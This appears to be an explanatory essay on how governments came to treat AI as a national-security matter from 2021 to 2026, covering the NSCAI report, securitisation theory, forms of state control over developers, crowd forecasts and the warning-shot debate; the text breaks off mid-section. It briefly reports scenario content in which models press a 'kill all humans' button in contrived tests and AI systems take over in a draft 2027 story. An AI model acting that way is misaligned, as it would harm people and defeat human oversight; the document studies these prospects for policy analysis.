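# Government awareness of AI as a national-security matter, 2021 to 2026: what was expected and how states responded

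## What counts as awareness, and what forms a response can take

Government awareness of AI as a national-security matter is the extent to which a state treats artificial intelligence as relevant to its military strength, its standing against rivals or the physical safety of its people. Officials show it in what they say, whom they hire, what they spend, which institutions they set up and what they require. From about 2020, forecasters and researchers tried to predict how far this awareness would spread by the middle of the decade and what governments would then do about the companies building the most capable systems.

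In the United States, home to the leading developers, the starting point in 2021 looked low. Congress had set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 15 members came from technology, business, universities and national security. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the commission's final report of March 2021, they wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and they called for a new White House council to steer technology strategy and $40 billion for AI research and development. The open questions for 2026 were how much of this message the government would take in, and whether it would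 respond with money and purchases, as the commission wished, or with controls on the developers.

### Tool, asset and hazard

A government can see AI as a military tool that its soldiers and spies use and that enemies will use against them. It can see AI as a strategic asset, consisting of chips, models and skilled people that keep the country ahead and that rivals should not get. Or it can see AI as a hazard in itself, which may do great harm even when a law-abiding domestic company built it, because the system has dangerous abilities or its developer loses control of it.

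A state that sees AI as a tool buys it, one that sees it as an asset guards it, and one that sees it as a hazard has reason to inspect and restrain its own companies, even though those companies supply its army and keep it ahead of rivals. A forecast that governments will take AI seriously is therefore almost uninformative unless the forecaster specifies which of these views they will hold.

The commission shows how different these kinds of awareness can be. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, circulated in January 2021, has one part on defending America and another on winning the technology competition. Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* shows that the final version kept both. Inside Defense, a trade publication, observed that the commission approached most of its findings "through the lens of competition with China". In their letter, Schmidt and Work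 attribute the dangers to hostile states, criminals and terrorists who use AI, or to American dependence on foreign chip plants. Their remedy is more AI at home, and they never raise the possibility that an American company's model might itself be the danger.

The commission did recognise some hazards, but they were hazards of AI as a weapon. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) highlighted its concern that military AI could make conflicts escalate, and the January draft has a chapter on the risks of AI-enabled warfare and another on how far commanders can trust such systems. The commission had also heard from groups with wider concerns. In September 2020, three organisations that work on AI risk sent it a joint submission, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future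 of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, 2020). The letter six months later dealt closely with AI as a tool and an asset but contained almost nothing on general-purpose models as a hazard.

Shared vocabulary makes such gaps hard to spot. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which terms appear near "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. They scored each pair of terms by how much more often the two appeared within the same 15-word window than chance would predict (0 means no more than chance, 1 means always together). The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in European Union texts (0.517), "robustness" in American texts (0.383), and "stability" in Chinese texts (0.242), where the single word *anquan* covers both safety and security.

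Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers use the same words but govern different things. Word proximity cannot prove that much, especially since the documents they name, such as the EU's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, are mostly about regulation and contain little about armies or chips. But the numbers are a good reason not to measure awareness of hazard by counting uses of "safety" in speeches.

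### A ladder of awareness

For each of these objects, awareness comes in degrees. A rough ladder has five rungs:

1. mentions in speeches
2. a published strategy
3. a dedicated office
4. money
5. binding acts

The forms of response run from the easiest for a government to make to the hardest. A minister can add a paragraph on AI to a speech with little effort. A published strategy commits departments to a position that outsiders can cite against them. An office employs people whose jobs depend on the subject, so they keep raising it after the minister has moved on. Funding has to compete with other claims on the budget, and a binding act (a statute, a regulation, or an order with legal force) takes something away from somebody who may sue. The commission's report counts as a published strategy, and only an advisory one, however urgent its language. The commission asked for an office and for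 money but could not provide either.

Governments sometimes skip steps. A trade ministry can restrict chips before an AI office exists, and a government may have adopted binding acts on AI as an asset while only making speeches about AI as a hazard. Governments also move back to earlier steps. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers tend to dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI as speculative, and they moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit after safety had been a focus of international meetings in 2023 and 2024. Headcounts, budgets and the number of legal acts are ways to measure these steps.

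### Securitisation

In *Security* (1998), the founding text of the Copenhagen School, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how an issue comes to count as a threat, regardless of whether the threat is real. In their scheme, an issue is non-political if the state does not deal with it, political if it is part of normal policy, with its budgets, debates and procedures, and securitised if it leaves ordinary politics altogether.

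Securitisation begins when an actor with some authority, such as a minister, declares a threat to the existence of something people value (the "referent object", often the state itself). The declaration is a "speech act", the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for words that perform an action when spoken, like "I do" at a wedding. On its own it is only a "securitising move", which succeeds if an audience (voters, legislators, other elites) accepts both the threat and the need for measures outside the normal rules. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates this by comparing road deaths with terrorism. Traffic kills far more people each year, but terrorism led governments to suspend civil rights after September 2001.

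By this standard, a government can be highly aware of AI without securitising it. The commission's 2021 letter was at most a securitising move. The commission named a threat to American security and prosperity and demanded "whole-of-nation action", but it asked for funding and a council, which Congress could approve in the usual way.

Floyd (2016) pointed out in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* that the 1998 book is inconsistent about how exceptional the measures must be. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde include emergency action and rule-breaking among the components of securitisation, but a page earlier they write that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure so long as someone argues that an existential threat exists. Floyd's own test requires neither an existential threat nor an approving audience. Securitisation succeeds under this test when someone identifies a threat that justifies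 a response, that person or a subordinate then changes behaviour, and the person who identified the threat cites it to justify the change.

Floyd also redefines "exceptional" for democracies, where governments rarely suspend the law. Exceptional measures now include new laws against the threat, new emergency powers, and the use of existing security machinery on a problem it has not handled before. Applying an old export statute to a language model for the first time would therefore qualify. Floyd's test is easier to apply to a historical record than the stricter 1998 standard, because declarations, actions and stated reasons all have dates. However, almost any defence purchase that an official justifies by citing China would pass it. The 1998 standard is still better for identifying the rare cases in which a government departs from its routine.

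Floyd describes and rejects a competing account, in which much modern security policy follows a logic of risk. Such policy consists of permanent programmes to reduce vulnerability, with no emergency or enemy involved. Routine testing of AI models fits that description rather well.

*Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, explains that the theory's founders regarded securitisation as a bad thing because it limits political debate and lets leaders tighten their hold on power. The founders preferred to see issues return to normal bargaining. *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, takes a more mixed view in the case of AI. It accepts that the security risks are real and that the state will act on them, and objects mainly to leaving the resulting power with intelligence agencies alone.

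### Forms of response

The measures open to a government differ most in how many decisions they take out of a company's hands.

*Buying* takes the fewest decisions away from the company. The state pays for models, computing power or services under contract, and the company may decline. A company that accepts still chooses what to train and release, although a large customer can attach conditions.

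A *reporting duty* requires a developer to tell the government about a model, a training run or an accident, but not to wait for permission. The duty may begin at a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations in training. It may also apply after release. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes compulsory incident reports on models already in public use, based on the American regimes for civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research.

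*Testing* gives officials or outside evaluators access to a model so they can measure what it can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. Testing may be voluntary or compulsory, and a bad result does not in itself stop a release.

*Exclusion of a supplier* bars a named company from government contracts, and sometimes from the work of other government contractors. The company can still build models and sell them to everyone else. But it loses revenue and reputation, and comes under pressure to change whatever the government objected to.

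An *export control* requires a government licence to provide listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. A chip maker under such a control loses some customers but keeps its home market. A control on an AI model can affect most of the developer's business if it has foreign users and foreign staff.

*Licensing* forbids a company to train or release a model until the government permits it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) outlines a version for the few models that pose credible security risks. Their developers would have to present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the risk stays below an acceptable level. The government might also prohibit the open release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

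In a *government-led project*, the state decides when training starts and stops, and it acquires the finished model. Participating companies become something like contractors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a case in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *AI Emergency Preparedness* mentions outright nationalisation as a possibility for systems that could automate military research.

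A *treaty* does not fit into this order, because it binds states. It affects companies through the national laws that implement it, which can range from requiring an exchange of information to imposing a ban. Its particular strength is that a developer cannot escape it by moving to another signatory country.

These categories are distinct in law but overlap in practice. Leicht argues that once a security agency sees every new model first and has weeks to consider it, officials can prolong the evaluation, and voluntary testing begins to work like a licensing requirement that no legislature passed. Enough powers of this sort could together give the state control without ownership, which some writers call soft nationalisation.

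### How to judge a forecast

Some of the best-known work on government responses consists of scenarios, which describe a course of events and explore what would follow. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants advised the US government after the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured an aggressive response that would have to bypass normal government procedure. The exercises are useful evidence of how advisers might reason, but the report does not estimate how likely the scenarios are, so events cannot prove it right or wrong.

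Verbal judgements are also hard to score. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts rated 11 categories of measures over three rounds in early 2025, and the researchers inferred that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 35%, and "near term" has no end date.

A probability can be scored if it comes with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which pools estimates from many forecasters, asked whether the U.S. federal government would enact legislation that substantively regulates AI systems or their development, or authorizes such regulation, before 1 January 2026. A "yes" required a bill that named AI explicitly, imposed binding requirements, went beyond general technology law, and became law by signature or over a veto. Executive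 orders, agency rules under existing statutes, research funding and study committees did not count. Congress enacted no such law, so the question resolved "no". The crowd's final forecast for "yes" was 1%.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. One forecaster on the platform had put the chance of a law at 5%, in an entry the RAND Forecasting Initiative dates to 6 June 2025. The crowd was already at 1% by then. The scores are:

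- forecaster: (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025
- crowd: (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so both did very well. If a law had passed, they would have scored 0.9025 and 0.9801, and the forecaster would have had the better score.

The squared gap has a useful property. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

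which is smallest when q equals p. Forecasters therefore do best by stating what they really believe. The same formula shows how little one question can settle. Estimates of 5% and 1% have equal expected scores when the true chance is 3%. If it was really 4%, the lone forecaster had the better estimate and still received the worse score. Only a long run of questions separates skill from luck.

The number of people behind a forecast also matters. Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, a similar question on another platform, showed a community prediction of 5%, but only four forecasters had contributed to it. The date of the forecast matters too. At the end of July 2025, the crowd on the RAND platform gave a 56% chance that the United States would introduce new or expanded export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights that year. By early December the crowd's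 estimate had fallen to 10%, so a score based on the summer forecast would differ greatly from one based on the last.

The "no" on the legislation question is also weak evidence of government inaction, because the question did not cover executive orders or agency rules. An American administration can use these to control exports, arrange tests or exclude a supplier without waiting for Congress, so a forecaster could put the chance of a statute at 1% and still expect a great deal of government action.

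## What forecasters expected in 2020 and 2021

In the best-documented forecasts of 2020 and 2021, forecasters treated AI as a tool or an asset. They estimated how much the Pentagon would spend on it and how far relations between the United States and China would worsen over trade, talent and chips. They gave no probability that a government would restrain its own AI companies.

### Three worlds for 2025

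In October 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, presented early results from Foretell. On this website, about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, estimated trends in technology and security. Crowds had a good record at such work. A team that pooled many people's estimates won every year of a forecasting tournament run from 2010 to 2014 by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Crowds do well on specific questions with near deadlines but, as Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) pointed out, struggle with the large ones that policymakers care about.

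Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried to get around this by working down from a large question to small ones. They started from two uncertainties, whether tension between the United States and China would rise and whether the AI industry would boom. Crossing the two gives four possible worlds for 2025. They dropped one of them, falling tension with a declining industry, because they judged it unlikely after consulting experts. The other three were:

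- *Tense Economic-Security Balance*: tension rises while the industry grows. Economic and security goals keep colliding, and deep divisions open between the Defense Department and the AI companies.
- *Virtually Integrated*: tension subsides and the industry flourishes, helped by public interest in automation and a remote, global workforce.
- *Domestic & Securitized*: tension rises while the economy deteriorates. The economy becomes less global, and AI companies rely more on defence money.

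"Securitized" has a looser meaning here than in the Copenhagen School. It refers mainly to who pays the AI companies, and the scenario requires no emergency measures.

For each world, Page and colleagues listed "predictors", developments that should come before it, and for each predictor one or more "metrics", figures that a crowd can forecast. Rising US-China tension had four metrics: trade between the two countries, O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Forecasters saw each metric's past values and estimated its future ones, but were not asked which world they expected.

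### Trend departure

To judge whether a forecast such as $505 billion in US-China trade for 2021 was unusual, CSET extrapolated each metric from its past values and measured how far the crowd's forecast lay from the extrapolation. To compare steady metrics with erratic ones, it divided that gap by the width of the extrapolation's 95% confidence interval, the range of values expected from past data. It called the result the trend departure.

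For trade in 2021, the crowd's $505 billion was $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide:

(505 − 647) / 156 = −142 / 156 ≈ −0.9

The metric was a decrease in trade, so CSET recorded the departure as 0.9. The interval extends half its width on either side of the projection, so a departure of 0.5 would be at its edge. The crowd's forecast was about $64 billion beyond that edge.

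In 2019 trade had fallen short of the projection by only $109 billion, but the interval was then $71 billion wide, which gives a larger departure of 1.5. The 2019 shock made later intervals wider. Trend departure is a weak measure of how hostile two governments are because it responds to change, and hostility that lasts long enough becomes part of the trend and scores zero.

The four tension metrics had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and their simple average is about 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the airspace incursions a tenth would raise it to 0.8. CSET did the same for four other predictors and checked which worlds each one favoured:

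| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tension | 0.6 | for | against | for |
| Defense Department investment in AI research | 0.2 | for | against | for |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | against | for | for |
| Skilled-labour migration | −0.3 | for | against | not used |
| Remote tech work | 5.2 | against | for | not used |

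Page and colleagues read this as a close race between Domestic & Securitized and Tense Economic-Security Balance, with commercial investment slightly favouring the latter. That reading depends on the direction of the departures and hardly at all on their size. By far the largest number in the table, 5.2 for remote work in the pandemic year, supported Virtually Integrated, the world they thought the data was moving away from. They did not add up the columns because, with so few metrics, another round of averaging would magnify any mistake in choosing and weighting them. Instead, they ranked the worlds by judgement and gave no probability that anyone could score.

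The ranking still holds up well. By 2025 the United States was restricting chip sales to China and the AI industry was booming, the combination that defines Tense Economic-Security Balance.

Government control of AI hardly features in the exercise. *Future Indices* mentions export controls only twice, in passing, once as a policy whose role would depend on which future arrived and once as a measure whose effect on American chipmakers analysts might try to estimate. Elsewhere, Foretell asked how many of five leading Chinese chipmakers would come under new American export controls. Early in 2021 the crowd gave 32% to none, 35% to one and 32% to two or more, or about a two-in-three chance that at least one would. Such controls would limit a rival's access to an asset rather than regulate developers at home.

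### The miss on defence contracts

CSET published its first scores in March 2021, in *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*. Across 16 metrics, the crowd's average error was 0.34 on the trend-departure scale, against 0.56 for the extrapolation alone. Two of the crowd's worst errors were about Defense Department spending on AI. The biggest at the time was on research contracts in the second half of 2020, for which the mean forecast was $441 million and the first count was $302.8 million, down from $490.5 million in the first half of the year. A reader that March could reasonably have concluded that people who follow AI overestimate the military's interest in it.

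The first count was too low, probably because of late paperwork. The final resolution of the archived question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020), is dated 26 April 2021 and puts spending between $400 million and $500 million, the range the crowd had thought most likely. According to the follow-up question, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2021), contracts can take up to 90 days to appear in the federal database. In a revised scoring, CSET gave the contracts a forecast departure of 0.5 and an actual departure of 0.4, and the crowd's average error over all 16 metrics fell to 0.28, compared with 0.54 for the extrapolation.

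The correction improved the crowd's Brier score, which here is the sum of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome across all the possible answers. The crowd's final forecast, from the lowest band to the highest, was 3%, 7%, 22%, 35% and 33%. If spending was $302.8 million, this forecast scores 0.85, which is worse than the 0.80 for putting 20% on every band. With the corrected figure, it scores 0.59.

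The crowd overestimated US defence grants for AI research. Its mean forecast was $94.6 million and the outcome was $41.3 million, according to *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021). It also overestimated the fall in US-China trade in 2020, forecasting a departure of −0.8 against an actual −0.5.

None of this is strong evidence of foresight over five years. There were only sixteen metrics, and the contracts question stayed open until 7 December 2020, more than five months into the six-month period it covered. CSET could not extend the record on contracts because it lost access to the commercial data and voided the follow-up question.

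The crowd was right about the direction of military spending, but its forecasts did not anticipate the scale. Brookings found that in one year of the early 2020s, the number of Defense Department AI contracts rose from 254 to 657, and their potential value rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion. Potential value is the most the contracts could eventually pay, so it isn't directly comparable to CSET's spending figures.

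### Experts on the Pentagon and Silicon Valley

Foretell's second large exercise examined the relationship between the Pentagon and technology companies, which deteriorates in the Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario. Google employees had protested against their company's work for the Pentagon in 2018, and observers disagreed about how serious the rift was. For *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) surveyed 17 people with a professional interest in the question, from the Defense Department, universities and companies including Google, Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten (59%) expected the relationship to improve over the next five years, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse.

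Page wanted to know whether the optimists and the rest disagreed about facts that a crowd could forecast. He drew up 19 metrics from interviews, and both the experts and the Foretell crowd forecast them. By early November 2021, the crowd's 382 members had made more than 2,700 forecasts.

The experts disagreed most clearly about the value of Pentagon contracts. The optimists expected the annual value of contracts with Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to reach $1.9 billion by the second quarter of 2024, while the other experts and the crowd expected about $1.4 billion. The crowd also sided with the other experts on the revenue of those five companies and on how many Americans would have low confidence in the military. It was more hopeful than either group about employee protests, putting the chance of an organised protest at a big technology company over military work within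 a year at 25%, compared with 38% among the optimists and 56% among the other experts.

Only those three disagreements were statistically significant. With 19 metrics and the usual 5% threshold, about one such result would be expected by chance, and the sample was only 17 people. The study is therefore better evidence of what informed people worried about than of who was right. Most of the 17 thought the relationship depended on an outside enemy, with 82% saying that more Chinese military aggression would improve it.

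Page defined the relationship as the flow of information, technology and talent between the state and the companies, so more exchange counted as improvement. That definition fits a buyer and its suppliers. Several of the experts named domestic and international regulation of AI as critical to the future of the relationship, but Page left regulation out of the metrics because it was hard to measure. As a result, nobody forecast whether the state might also become the companies' regulator.

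### The commission's remedies

The final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2021, opened with three government failings, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) summarised. The government lacked the organisation and resources to win a technology competition against a committed rival. It was also unprepared to defend against threats that used AI, and to adopt AI quickly for its own security work.

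In their letter, Schmidt and Work saw "exciting experimentation and a few small AI programs" in government, but they thought the biggest obstacle to buying, building and using AI was a shortage of skilled people. They did not think a handful of new posts for Silicon Valley technologists would fix it. They proposed a Digital Service Academy to train technical staff as seriously as the country trains military officers, along with a civilian reserve and easier immigration for skilled workers.

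Chips were their other main concern. One plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They wanted about $35 billion in federal money and incentives to revive chip production in the United States. They called their $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment" and envisioned hundreds of billions in federal spending in the years ahead. For comparison, they cited the interstate highways, to which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars. They wanted the new White House council to do for technology what the National Security Council had done for foreign policy after the Second World War.

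The people proposing these remedies think the state has too little AI. Early reception of the plan was similar. *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published in Defense One by two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the plan should be the first part of a national technology strategy and a government-wide effort to protect American leadership.

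Schmidt and Work also gave a reason to act early, borrowed from Henry Kissinger, that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least and have often lost it by the time they know enough. They used this to argue for spending, not for precautions against dangerous models, though it applies equally to both.

### "What 2026 looks like"

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022 as realistically as he could, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, and so on to 2026. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story, and he attached no probabilities to its events.

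The story is mostly about technology, and governments appear at only a few points. By 2024 China and the United States are in "a full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs, but this does little to slow hardware progress overall. Russia uses language models to produce cheap propaganda. The Chinese Communist Party, pleased with its progress in assimilating Xinjiang and Hong Kong, brings forward its private timetable for taking Taiwan. By 2026 various countries have a patchwork of rules against AI propaganda. A law might cover Facebook but not the *New York Times*, or advertisers but not political campaigns, and enforcement is often poor. The American and many other Western governments are "gears-locked", because their politicians are themselves shaped by the polarised information around them.

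No American security agency plays any part in the story's five years. No military buys the models, and there is no official testing, licensing or secret project. Officials in the story also have little reason for alarm. In 2024 the models make obvious mistakes that companies correct easily. In 2025 researchers find that some models will press a "kill all humans" button in certain situations, but few people care, because researchers can contrive a situation to make a model do almost anything.

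In a later comment on the essay, Kokotajlo explained that AI systems take over in his unfinished draft for 2027. The world he described was about a year from that point, so it is odd that the strongest action any government had taken against its own AI companies was a badly enforced rule on propaganda.

#### How the story fared

By 2026 Kokotajlo had founded the AI Futures Project, which produces detailed scenarios of AI development. That year he went through the essay with an interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) and said that reality had come closer to the story than he had expected. Chip restrictions were the only government measure they assessed.

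The chip battle began earlier than in the story, with broad American export controls in October 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario, lists the date among the story's errors. That is a little harsh, since there was a chip battle in 2024, as the story had said. But the forecast was also less daring than it may look now, because Kokotajlo, like the Foretell crowd, expected an existing policy to grow. The United States had put the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua on a trade blacklist in 2018 and restricted sales to SMIC, another large Chinese chipmaker, in 2020.

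He says that he "basically missed" on propaganda. AI-made propaganda exists, but not to the extent he feared, and the internet did not split into separate political territories, each with its own software. He suggests to Collier that governments, parties and companies may have been slow to use the technology for propaganda, although he is no longer sure of that. Another explanation he gives is that big technology companies stopped pushing public debate to the left, which removed a reason for conservatives to build their own systems. He accepts that the effect may be as large as he predicted but hidden, since people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results.

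The essay's prediction of a patchwork of rules was more accurate. American states, for example, have passed differing laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. But some of these laws predate the essay, so this too continued an existing trend.

Political gridlock is the hardest of these predictions to judge. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in 2025, which fits the prediction, but the executive branch imposed the chip controls without waiting for new legislation. Kokotajlo's explanation for the gridlock is also much weaker now, because it depended on a wave of propaganda that did not appear.

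An outside assessment, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), suggests that this pattern extends beyond governments. Its author selected 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share judged fully correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The author had the impression that technical claims had done better than claims about society. The grading took about an hour and was mostly intuitive, so the totals are rough. Still, *What 2026 Looks Like* earned its reputation by foreseeing chatbots and AI agents, which is a poor reason to trust what it said about governments.

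### Why governments did not seem to mind

On 23 December 2021, Ozzie Gooen posted a question on an internet forum titled *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* (Gooen, 2021). Several companies were openly saying that they meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gooen noted that much of the writing on AGI held that a firm with a dominant lead might be able to break into weapons systems, dominate vital parts of the economy or stop anyone else from building a rival. He would expect officials to react if a company announced that it was developing a private nuclear arsenal or the means to hack any computer on the planet. Yet he heard only "crickets" about AGI, with governments treating these companies like any other exciting AI business.

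Gooen did not think ignorance could explain it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that surpasses humans, had been a bestseller in 2014, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had both discussed the subject in public. He guessed that officials took the companies' claims for marketing. Readers suggested that the companies were ridiculously overconfident, that governments were incompetent, or that AGI would arrive gradually and give no single company a dominant position. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, most commenters thought AGI was a pipe dream.

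One commenter compared AGI with other grand plans of the time, such as colonising Mars, replacing national currencies with cryptocurrency and generating cheap power from nuclear fusion, and said governments paid less attention to all of these than their promoters' claims would justify. Another replied that this need not be irrational, because governments did take the ordinary side of such businesses seriously, including SpaceX's rocket launches and the tax evasion and investor protection issues raised by cryptocurrency. They ignored only the outcomes they thought would never happen. On this view, officials in 2021 were treating AI companies the same way as these other businesses, and would change their behaviour if they saw evidence that AGI was really possible.

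The post is only limited evidence of low awareness, because Gooen wrote it quickly, said he was no expert on government, and could see only what officials did in public. But the work of people with much better access gives a similar impression. Schmidt and Work had led two years of study inside Washington, and they wrote almost nothing in their letter about general-purpose models as a danger. Page's study, whose experts included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, dealt with contracts and recruitment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, was also pessimistic about governments that year.

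Gooen wrote that government inattention "can change dramatically and quickly", particularly in the United States. He gave no date or probability, so the remark cannot be scored as a forecast. Unlike Kokotajlo's story, though, it allowed for the possibility that the US government might start paying attention before 2027.

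## Whether an alarming event would move governments

Some of Gooen's readers suspected that officials ignored AGI in 2021 because they did not believe in it. If so, a frightening demonstration might change their minds. People who study AI risk call such an event a warning shot, meaning an incident that shows a serious danger without causing a catastrophe. Two of the field's best-known pessimists thought governments would respond badly even after a warning shot, mainly on the evidence of Covid-19.

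### The pessimists' argument

On 14 September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the future of AI with fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo in a chatroom. According to the index that MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, published with the logs, he predicted that governments would not prepare for the effects of AI, coordinate around them or otherwise engage with them competently. He was a little more careful in the conversation itself, where he put the chance above 50% that any particular government, such as the American or British one, would do no better before AGI than governments had done before the 2020 pandemic or the 2007 mortgage defaults. He added that two cabinet officials from two countries might hold a high-level discussion.

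Yudkowsky expected that if governments did react, they would do the wrong thing in some unpredictable way. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests while the official tests were giving bad results.

Ngo suggested another possible lesson from Covid, that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. He pointed to the lockdowns, which Yudkowsky admitted he had not foreseen. Ngo raised this to show that Yudkowsky was choosing the gloomiest reading of the evidence, not as his own forecast. Yudkowsky replied that governments that cautious would have agreed on an effective worldwide ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous), which they had not done.

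A year later Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, built a whole argument on this example, posting as So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Covid cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, so governments had a very loud warning about dangerous pathogens.
2. Gain-of-function research is much easier to restrict than AI. Governments often pay for it themselves and only a few researchers want it, whereas AI has enormous economic forces behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
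3. Advocates tried to get the research restricted after Covid and achieved approximately nothing.
4. Governments that fail at the easy task after a loud warning will not manage the hard one.

Soares had told people in effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers towards problems such as pandemics and AI risk, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. He thought the practice run had failed, and that anyone who still relied on governments had to explain why sensible advisers would have much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

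The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that Covid is a warning about gain-of-function research. That is true only if such research contributed to the pandemic, which is still disputed. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that many experts accept that a laboratory accident in Wuhan might have started the pandemic, but disagree about whether the laboratory's experiments counted as gain-of-function. A government could therefore take Covid very seriously without concluding that virologists were to blame.

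### Replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, replying under Soares's post, said the only good counterargument he had heard was that a government can be incompetent at one task and competent at another, even a harder one, and that Covid was a single case. He suggested this left perhaps a 10% hope that governments would behave sanely on AGI.

A little arithmetic shows how far one example should move anybody. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that governments handle such shocks well one time in three, or only one time in twenty. After one failure, the probability of the more hopeful view is

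(2/3) / (2/3 + 19/20) ≈ 0.41,

down from 0.5. That is a modest change. The failure counts for more if competence is much the same across a government, because then failing at an easy task is a bad sign for every harder one. Kokotajlo and Soares really disagree about this correlation.

Other readers offered cases in which governments had acted strongly. The United States reorganised much of its security policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons under the Nunn-Lugar programme, and it set up a system to track asteroids before one had hit a city. Countries banned chemical weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg saying of such bans that things are "easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Armies had found chemical weapons of limited use, and industry could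 replace the ozone-damaging chemicals.

This supports Soares's argument, since almost everyone wants AI. Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample, because many states had reason to want them and few have them. But the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out in the same discussion that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading and could put pressure on the smaller states they protected.

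Chan was more hopeful about AI than Soares for several other reasons. Washington already saw AI as a security matter, especially in relation to China, and the subject was less partisan than Covid. Chan also expected advocates to improve with practice. Campaigners for more housing in California had dealt clumsily with the state government and the media when they started about ten years earlier, but had since won a series of legal changes. On this view, even if a warning produces no law, advocates may learn from it which officials to call next time.

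Another reader raised the serious objection that concern about China might make things worse by persuading the government to build dangerous systems first. The strength of this objection depends on whether officials see AI as an asset to protect or as a hazard in itself, and an alarming event could strengthen either view.

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, thought Soares was wrong to focus on governments and expected a warning shot to matter mainly by changing what AI companies did. They may be right, but they concede most of what Soares had said about governments.

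### What must exist before the shock

Political scientists have studied for decades why some disasters lead to new laws and others do not. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three processes that run largely independently in government. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. And the politics change, through elections, new appointments or a shift in the public mood. A law becomes likely when all three coincide and somebody is ready to connect them, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window usually closes soon, because attention shifts or officials feel they have dealt with the matter.

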